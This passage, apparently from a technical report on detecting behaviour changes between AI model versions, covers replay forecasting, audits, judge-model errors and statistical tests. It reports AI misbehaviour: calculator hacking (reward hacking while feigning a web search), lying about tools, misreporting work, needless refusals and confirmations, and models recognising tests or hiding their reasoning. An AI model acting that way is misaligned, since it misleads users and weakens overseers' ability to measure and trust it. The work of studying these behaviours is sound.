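Part of that advantage comes from extremist content, which accounted for three of the 13 large changes. None of the models had failed a single difficult prompt about extremism, so that test predicted no change and was counted wrong all three times. Without extremism, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap. But the three misses also show a weakness of fixed tests, because a test that every version passes can't detect a change. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with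 GPT-5.4.

Among the large changes, the replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the rate rose by two thirds.

A much simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did better than the difficult prompts. The table compares this method's errors with those of replay for six of the 20 behaviours. All rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

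| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
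| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while a developer who relied on the old rate would have had no warning. But replay also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became somewhat more common.

Replay had no overall advantage across the 20 behaviours. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it had made the counts that later occurred. Replay scored better on 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if replay had no advantage, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about two times in three. Replay's very low forecast for calculator hacking contributed heavily to its worse average, but the average would still have been slightly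 worse without that behaviour.

Williams and colleagues explain that the old rate was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other nine. The result for the 11 is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only cases in which the old rate turned out to be wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. It is probably sensible to read the replayed conversations when replay predicts a large change, and to keep the old rate as the best guess when it predicts little change.

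The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 behaviour-model pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the replay forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

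Only the GPT-5.4 figures are close to forecasts in the usual sense, because OpenAI already knew the outcomes for the earlier models. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, which are the ones in the table. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April. The March forecasts had no overall advantage over the old rates either (p = 0.64).

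The researchers found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured replay. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The other had weakened the estimates based on difficult prompts. Replay beat those estimates for 8 of the 9 kinds of disallowed content before the corrections (p = 0.006) and for 6 afterwards (p = 0.047). The researchers write that the later result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

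### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users talk about different things after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live product properly. The researchers call these prefix error and environment error. To separate them, they waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. In this same-model control, the model and the users' messages are unchanged, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one comes from the environment. To find the prefix error, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to old prefixes with its replies to new ones.

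Suppose that a new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies when it replays old conversations, in 12 when it replays its own, and in 30 in real use. The prefix error is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2, and the environment error is 30 ÷ 12, or 2.5. Their product is the full error, 3. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the old conversations had given a rate of 15, the prefix error would have been 0.8, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 2, although the environment was just as unrealistic.

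The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replay generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. They find this encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what users will ask. That is reasonable, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

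The study also found that the rate of a typical behaviour in real use varied more from week to week during one model's life than it changed from that model to the next. Only the largest changes between versions exceeded the largest changes within one. OpenAI updates a model's standing instructions while the model is in use, so some of the variation within one version may come from those updates. A developer who compared the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily blame the new model for a change that had some other cause. A replay reduces this problem, because both versions can answer the same messages.

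The weeks the prefixes come from also matter. The researchers drew theirs from a long period to cover more subjects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Calculator hacking

The audit in step 3 is supposed to find behaviour that nobody has thought to count. The only evidence that it can do so comes from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user who asked a question involving a sum might therefore think the answer came from a source, when the model had only done arithmetic. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period.

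Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 replay conversations from before its release, and their audit found the behaviour. The original replies came from GPT-5, so the behaviour could appear in the new replies even if it was absent from the old ones. The researchers conclude that the audit would have caught it before release, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI notes that this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in its comparison.

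For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers infer that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This inference depends on the audit detecting anything that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and one success isn't enough to establish that it does.

Calculator hacking was also the behaviour that replay forecast worst. Its rate was predicted to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to the environment. Because the behaviour involves a tool, it may be especially sensitive to differences between the replay and the live product. Replay can find a new behaviour as long as it appears in some replies, but can forecast its rate accurately only if it appears as often as in real use.

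### Whether a model can recognise a replay

A replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, because its prefixes come from real conversations, which probably contain fewer signs of a test than invented prompts. The researchers checked this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
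| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

For the first row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and decided whether it came from a test or from real use. The result shows how recognisable the transcripts are, not whether the model noticed anything while replying. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

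The other two rows come from the model's own reasoning as it replied, and they show the same pattern. The traditional tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotage. Their rates varied widely, but every one was far easier to recognise as a test than the replay was.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A candidate model tested before release has to continue from an older model's replies, and it might notice that they are not in its own style. The figures can't show how often that would happen.

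They also may not hold for newer models. The AI publication Transformer quotes the testing group Apollo as saying that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed more evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Similarly, Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse than the test results.

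### Replaying the work of agents

Developers can replay a chat from its text, but an agent's work also depends on files, programs and websites that keep changing. For example, if a candidate model takes over partway through a program repair that an agent did last Tuesday, a file it tries to open may have changed or disappeared since then. Letting the candidate work on the company's live systems could also cause the damage that the replay is meant to predict.

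OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this second model writes the result that the command would have produced. To keep the results realistic, the researchers let it see the original run, so that it could return the same result, including any failures, if the candidate gave the same command. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at that moment and could actually run commands on it. It could search a database of past commands and their results, and read from network services without changing anything on them.

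The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated endings of each run and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

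This is a strong result, but it depends on the judge. The researchers alternately improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, which made the test harder than a single attempt would have been. A more capable model might still see differences that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI acknowledges in its later post that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal that an environment is artificial, and that newer models are getting better at spotting these inconsistencies. The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and these runs may not be typical.

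A same-model control further supported the method. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). In replays made before its release, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper doesn't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour at OpenAI, so the method's accuracy for a new agent is still unclear.

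### Behaviour that a replay can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect replay in these experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of ten million, a replay of a million conversations will probably not contain any such failure. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of them daily.

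Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it. For example, if 1% of conversations concern weapons, a developer could make them half the sample and give each a fiftieth of its normal weight in the forecast. This works only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests and auditing agents to look for rare and severe failures.

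A replay also covers only one reply. Conversations in which a model slowly gives way, like those in which Bowman and colleagues saw models begin to encourage delusions, can appear in a replay if the prefix is long enough. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies in that prefix. If the new model would have ended the discussion at the first message, the replay puts it in a situation it would rarely reach in real use. A new model might also lead users into situations that no old conversation contains. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, although OpenAI thinks the approach may be worth returning to.

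The forecasts also rely on people using the new model much as they used the old one. If a release adds a tool, no stored conversation will include requests that depend on it. People may also bring different tasks to a much more capable model. The four models in the study followed one another within about seven months, so the results provide little evidence of how replay would perform after a larger jump in capability.

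For misaligned behaviours, the judge also often needs the chain of thought to tell a lie from an honest mistake, since a false statement looks the same either way. If future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions, the forecast and the check after release could both miss the same cases and still agree.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that there was little reason to expect this to work, because the conversations were two to three years old and users knew their chats would be published.

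The WildChat forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations and 1.75 with OpenAI's own. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at similar rates in the WildChat replays and in real use. An outside tester with a suitable audit could therefore have found it without private conversations, but only once the model was available to test.

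WildChat works least well for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. By their raw measure, errors were about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so a model has few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

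Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's accuracy fell most when it had to decide whether a model was concealing its uncertainty, which is hard to tell without seeing how certain the model was.

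Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, although Petri uses invented scenarios about serious misconduct and WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests.

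This agreement might mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations is a good guide to its behaviour in extreme ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that ordinary faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals have a large effect on Petri's overall scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misconduct. They can't tell which explanation is right. They also warn that GPT-5.4, the judge, may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

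## Telling a real difference from noise and finding its cause

All the methods described so far produce a list of apparent differences between two versions. Some will be accidents of sampling, and others will be mistakes by the judge model. Of the real differences, some will come from something other than the model, and many won't matter. Checking for these problems in that order saves work, because there is no need to find the cause of a difference that disappears on a second run.

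### Ruling out chance

The first check is a same-model control. The developer runs the old version twice on the same tasks, treats the second set of traces as the new version's, and puts both sets through the whole comparison, including the judge. Any difference between them is noise, and the difference between the old and new versions has to exceed it. The new version needs its own control, because it may vary more from run to run than the old one.

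The control should also contain the same sources of variation as the real comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the outcomes changed (*When LLMs get significantly worse*). When they switched to different hardware or serving software, which in theory makes no difference, between 2.4% and 2.8% changed. A control that uses only one machine will therefore underestimate the noise in a comparison that uses two.

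The next step is to compare the versions task by task. In this invented example, two versions each attempt 500 programming tasks once, and the behaviour of interest is submitting a change without running the tests.

| | New version does it | New version does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version does it** | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| **Old version does not** | 45 | 350 | 395 |
| **Total** | 125 | 375 | 500 |

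The rate rose from 21% to 25%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 70 tasks on which the versions differed. If both were equally prone to the behaviour, each of these tasks would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

(new only − old only)² ÷ (new only + old only) = (45 − 25)² ÷ (45 + 25) = 5.7

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that two equally prone versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. If the developer ignored the matching and compared 25% with 21% as though they came from different tasks, the p-value would be about 0.13, and the change would look like luck. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the matching makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is in typical comparisons of a model with a compressed copy. With matching, they could detect a drop in accuracy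 as small as 0.3 percentage points.

The formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when the versions rarely differ. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method solves 8 problems that another fails, and fails 1 that the other solves. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.02, but an exact calculation that treats these nine problems as fair coin tosses gives 0.04.

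McNemar's test also detects only a net change. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the new version gained 30 and lost 30, so the test statistic is zero even though 60 outcomes changed. The same-model control can reveal such a difference because it shows how many outcomes change by chance. If that number is about 40, give or take 4 or 5, then 60 is far too many to be due to chance.

Kübler and colleagues are wary of counting changed outcomes. One compressed copy of the small Llama model changed 8.7% of outcomes with no measurable loss of accuracy, and they consider it a false alarm to call such a copy degraded. That is fair if only accuracy matters. But 8.7% is several times the change produced by a rerun or different hardware, so the copy does answer differently, and someone who relied on a particular answer might notice.

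They also suggest dropping questions whose outcomes never change, since these add cost to the test but no information. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same outcome in all ten runs of the original model. Dropping such questions is sensible when comparing scores but risky when comparing traces, because the new version may have started to edit the tests on a task that both versions always pass.

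### Repeated runs and long lists of behaviours

All the runs of a task share whatever is peculiar to that task, so a developer who runs 100 tasks 16 times each should not count 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a new version deletes a file whenever the instructions contain a certain phrase, and one task contains it. The developer will see 16 deletions, which show that the version reliably deletes the file on that task but reveal very little about how many other tasks would trigger deletions.

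Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because a test contains one set of questions and not another that would have been just as suitable. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind. For the difference between two versions, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is:

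standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks)

The table works this out for an invented case with a data variance of 0.04 and a prediction variance of 0.12.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |

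With 100 tasks, the error cannot fall below 2.0 points, however many times each task is repeated. Treating the 1,600 runs as independent would give an error of 1.0 point, less than half the true figure.

Running each task several times is still useful. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the questions are matched, prediction noise (variation between a model's answers to the same question) is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unmatched comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Matching the problems and averaging several answers to each lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data cover only right and wrong answers, though, and a habit such as deleting files may depend more on the task.

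To get a realistic margin of error from repeated runs, an analyst can draw random samples of whole tasks rather than single runs and see how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this method to peer reviews of scientific papers. The study had 65,704 pairs of review comments to classify, but they came from only 82 papers, so it resampled the papers.

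The p-value of 0.02 is also weaker evidence if the developer tested many behaviours, because some will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten behaviours, the threshold becomes 0.5%, and a p-value of 0.02 no longer passes.

Zhao and colleagues applied this correction when they compared their six behavioural traits with models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire. Three of the 30 correlations were significant at the 5% level before the correction, and none were after it. Models that described themselves as extraverted were hardly more likely to write energetically (a correlation of 0.07). Asking two versions about their habits is therefore a poor substitute for reading their traces.

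Bonferroni's correction can be too strict when there are many tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used, limits the expected share of findings that are false. For ten tests and a 5% limit, it ranks the p-values from the smallest, compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.01 and so on in steps of 0.005, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012, the result of 0.017 would come fourth and pass, because its threshold is 0.02.

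Neither correction works if the developer miscounts the tests. A developer who notices something odd in a thousand traces and then tests it on the same traces has in effect tested everything they might have noticed. This is another reason to use new tasks.

A change may also affect only one kind of task. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the results is the best way to detect a general decline, while testing the largest single drop is best for a decline confined to one benchmark. They therefore run both tests, plus a third that is a compromise between them, and raise an alarm if any of the three gives a significant result. In theory this could triple the false alarm rate, but the increase was usually smaller in their simulations.

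### A test that can stop early

Repeatedly checking a comparison as results come in also leads to false findings. A developer who calculates a p-value after every hundred prompts and stops at the first one below 5% has many chances of a false alarm. The usual solution is to fix the number of prompts in advance, but this wastes money if the change is large enough to detect early.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describe a test that allows constant checking. It takes the form of a betting game:

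1. The tester sends the same prompt to the old model and the current one. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example on how toxic it is.
2. A small neural network, trained only on scores from earlier prompts, converts each of the two scores into a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It aims to give higher values to scores that are typical of the old model.
3. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. The software multiplies this wealth by (1 + value for the old model − value for the current model) ÷ e^tolerance.
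4. If the wealth reaches 20, the test reports a change and stops. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the next prompt follows.

If the two models behave alike, no betting strategy can make the bettor richer on average, because the network is fixed before the new scores arrive. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a one in 20 (5%) chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20. This limit holds however long the run lasts, so the tester can check the wealth after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

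The tolerance determines how large a change the test ignores. If the network increases the wealth by a steady 3% per prompt at a tolerance of zero, the wealth passes 20 after 102 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 raises that to 154 prompts. At 0.03, the wealth slowly shrinks, and the test never reports a change. Formally, the tolerance is the largest acceptable distance between the two models' scores, where the distance is the biggest average gap that a network of this type could find.

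Richter and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which they retrained on unsafe replies. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama almost 80% of the time, and it needed only a few hundred prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, fewer than 5% of the tests gave a false alarm. A conventional test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for each of two models, and none of these counts is large enough to make the comparison as good evidence for the method as the mathematical guarantee.

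Comparing a model with itself can help to set the tolerance. The researchers set it at 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama and itself under different sampling settings. They then tested five copies of Llama that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation. All five had become somewhat more toxic, and at this tolerance the test detected all of them in every run. One was more toxic than a model trained specifically to refuse less.

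The result can depend heavily on the tolerance, which is the largest change the test ignores. In a translation test, researchers set it to the change caused by adding examples to the prompt. For the small Llama the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test nearly always distinguished the model from Aya, a specialist multilingual model, within 100 prompts. Examples had a much bigger effect on the large Llama, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. The test then found no difference between the large Llama and a larger Aya in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher.

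The test detects a change in scores but not whether they improved or worsened. Aya, for example, triggered it by translating well. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. It can monitor several behaviours at once, but only with one overall tolerance, so a developer who wanted a stricter tolerance for deception than for tone would have to run separate tests and correct for the number of tests. It also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which is hard to build for something like deception.

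### Errors made by the judge

Suppose a judge model flags 60 of 50,000 traces from the new version for deceiving the user, and 30 of 50,000 from the old one. The ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the judge wrongly flags one clean trace in 2,000, about 25 of the flags in each group are false. That leaves about 35 real cases against about 5, so the true ratio is closer to 7 than to 2.

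The corrected ratio is also much less certain, because 5 is the small difference between two noisy numbers. Even if the rate of false flags were known exactly, the data would fit any true ratio above about 1.9, with no upper limit because all 30 of the old version's flags could be false.

The best remedy here is for people to read all 90 flagged traces, which takes a day or two and removes the false flags from both groups. For a longer list, an analyst can use a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

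true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean traces it does not flag. Both are estimated from a sample labelled by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a GPT-5.4 judge. If such a judge flagged 10% of traces, the rate corrected for the judge's errors would be about 8%.

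These are respectable figures, but a judge like this would make too many errors to be useful for rare behaviour. It would wrongly flag about 1,600 of 50,000 clean traces, and 60 real cases would be hard to find among them. The specificity also came from only 94 clean examples, of which the judge got 3 wrong. Establishing an error rate of one in 2,000 would take tens of thousands of clean traces. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

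People need to read a random sample of unflagged traces as well as the flagged ones, to find failures the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handled real customer transactions, a judge detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and flagged nothing on one data set. The study concludes that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. If the judge misses the same share of cases in both versions, the ratio of their failure rates stays correct but is calculated from fewer cases.

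A judge that errs at different rates on the two versions is a more serious problem. If it wrongly flagged 11 in 10,000 clean traces from the new version and 5 in 10,000 from the old one, about 55 of the new version's flags and 25 of the old version's would be false. That would leave five real cases in each group, so the judge's errors would account for the entire apparent doubling. This could happen if the new version's writing style caused more false flags.

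In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they translated an agent benchmark from English into ten other languages. The judge's instructions contained only English examples, so the judge could mark a correct action in another language as wrong. They rewrote the instructions and checked the judge against human labels in every language. A developer can likewise check the judge against human labels for each model version, instead of assuming that the error rates measured on the old version still apply.

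Judges may also favour models related to themselves, although the evidence is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, so differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges seemed to favour answers written in their own style even without the names.

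The evidence that judge models favour models from their own family is weaker than the evidence that they favour their own answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which concerns judges that also read images, found signs of favouritism among Qwen-based models in 9 of 12 pairings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted the ratings of humans and unrelated judges, and found no family effect for any of three models.

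A judge model's preference for its own family matters less when a developer compares successive versions than when models from different companies are compared, because both versions belong to the same family. Using one of the two versions as the judge is a greater risk, since it may favour its own traces over the other version's. A judge from another company avoids this, and if it finds the same difference as the version used as a judge, favouritism is a less likely explanation.

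### Finding the cause

A real difference in behaviour may come from something other than the model. Developers often release a new version with a new system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation), an updated harness, a different reasoning budget or new safeguards. Any of these can change behaviour, as the extra line in Gemini's instructions and the safety filter around Claude Opus 4 did.

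The way to separate these causes is to change one at a time. Imagine that needless refusals rise from 2% to 6% after a release that included both a new model and a new system prompt. The developer runs all four combinations on the same requests:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| **New model** | 2.5% | 6.0% |

The new model alone adds 0.5 points and the new prompt alone adds 2.5. Together they add 4 points, so one point of the increase appears only when both are present. The new model would have looked almost harmless if tested only with the old prompt. Testing only the complete product might have led someone to blame the model for the whole increase. The easiest fix is probably to rewrite the prompt.

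If the harness, reasoning budget and safety filter also changed, there are 32 combinations of old and new components, which may be too many to run. A developer can instead test the changes one at a time, first by adding each to the old product and then by removing each from the new one. If a change has a different effect in the two directions, it interacts with another change, and all four combinations of that pair are worth testing.

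A reasoning setting called "medium" may allow different amounts of thinking in two versions, so it helps to compare them once at the same setting and once at roughly the same number of reasoning tokens. Caciolai and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at several levels of effort to check whether the default settings had caused the gap between English and other languages. The gap was still there at the highest level.

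The developer can switch off the safety filters in a secure test, or record each time a filter intervenes, so that the analysis doesn't count a blocked reply as the model's own refusal. An outside tester usually can't do either, and often can't see the system prompt, so they can establish that the product has changed but should be cautious about attributing the change to the model.

The software that serves a model is another possible cause. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed copy of a large Llama model and saw its accuracy fall from 57% to 18%, a drop large enough to show without a statistical test that something had gone wrong. When they ran part of the test on the same copy with different serving software, the drop was much smaller, which pointed to a bug in the first program. Similarly, Caciolai and colleagues found that one model, Kimi 2.6, scored close to zero in the harness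 they used for the other six, so they had to run it in another.

Sometimes the only way to find the cause is to read the failures and sort them. The agents in the multilingual study scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. The researchers attributed 55% of this gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to faulty translations of the tasks, and 10% to errors by the automatic grader. Nearly half of a large and consistent difference therefore came from the test. In some of these cases, an agent had made a harmless mistake and corrected it, but the grader penalized the extra actions.

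### Deciding whether a difference matters

A difference that remains after these checks may be an intended change, a neutral change of style or a regression. Developers can usually recognise an intended change because they know what they were trying to change. Gemini 3 Pro offers crisis helplines only to users who mention self-harm, which looks like a deliberate correction, but an outsider can't be sure. An intended change can also have unintended consequences. For example, a model trained to refuse less may refuse fewer dangerous requests as well as fewer harmless ones.

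Whether a change is a matter of style or a regression depends partly on who is using the model, as it did with GPT-4's formatting marks. For a commercial model with many kinds of users, it is worth considering how a change would affect other software before calling it neutral.

A developer's published behaviour specification is a useful standard for judging changes between versions because the developer wrote it before seeing the results. If the specification requires the model to follow a user's formatting instructions, then adding formatting marks to code when the user asked for only code is a regression, however small. If it requires honesty, a version that more often falsely claims to have run the tests has regressed, even if users are just as satisfied with the code.

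The specification can't settle every case. A statement of general principles probably won't specify how many spaces should indent a line of Python or whether a brave firefighter in a story should be a man. Its principles can also conflict, and judge models can disagree about what a rule means, as Zhang and colleagues found. A person therefore needs to check a judge model's verdict that one version violates the specification more often. Where the specification is unclear or doesn't cover a case, the developer should record the decision as a judgement, with reasons, and not as an application of the rules.

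A rare regression can be more urgent than a frequent one, as with the harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues found in the retrained Qwen model. Converting rates into numbers of cases helps when comparing two regressions. A rise from 30 to 60 real cases in 50,000 runs is only 0.06 percentage points, but a service with a million runs a day would have 600 more cases every day. That hardly matters if each case is a reply with a clumsy heading, but the service can't be released if each is a deleted customer database.

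Prevalence can be measured, but severity has to be judged by how much harm one case does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the user is likely to notice in time. It is safer to report the two separately, because a single score that multiplies them and adds up the results would let many small improvements in style cancel out one rare disaster.

### Problems that more data do not cure

All these checks assume that a version behaves roughly the same in tests as in use. If the new version recognises tests more often than the old one, the comparison can be wrong even with a perfect judge and unlimited data. In the following invented example, both versions misbehave in 10% of runs where they don't recognise the test and 2% of runs where they do.

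| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognises the test | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not recognise the test | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when it does | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour measured in the test | 8.4% | 3.6% |

Measured misbehaviour falls by more than half, although the two versions would behave equally well in real use. More runs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The error can also go the other way, since some models behave worse when they think they are in a test. This problem is part of the dispute over how to interpret the results of GPT-6 Astra.

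One remedy is to compare only the runs in which neither version mentions a test. This would work in the table, where both rates would be 10%. In practice it can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the runs in which it notices nothing may be the easier or less tempting ones. The result is still worth reporting next to the overall rate, because a difference that disappears in these runs is suspect.

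A better control is to vary how realistic the test is. The developer writes two forms of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and runs the old and new models on each. If the new model's advantage is smaller on the realistic form, at least some of it probably comes from recognising the test. Replays of real conversations also help because they are realistic, as the low rates of test awareness in OpenAI's experiments suggest. A developer with access to the model's internals could also try to suppress the features that respond to signs of a test and see whether misbehaviour rises.

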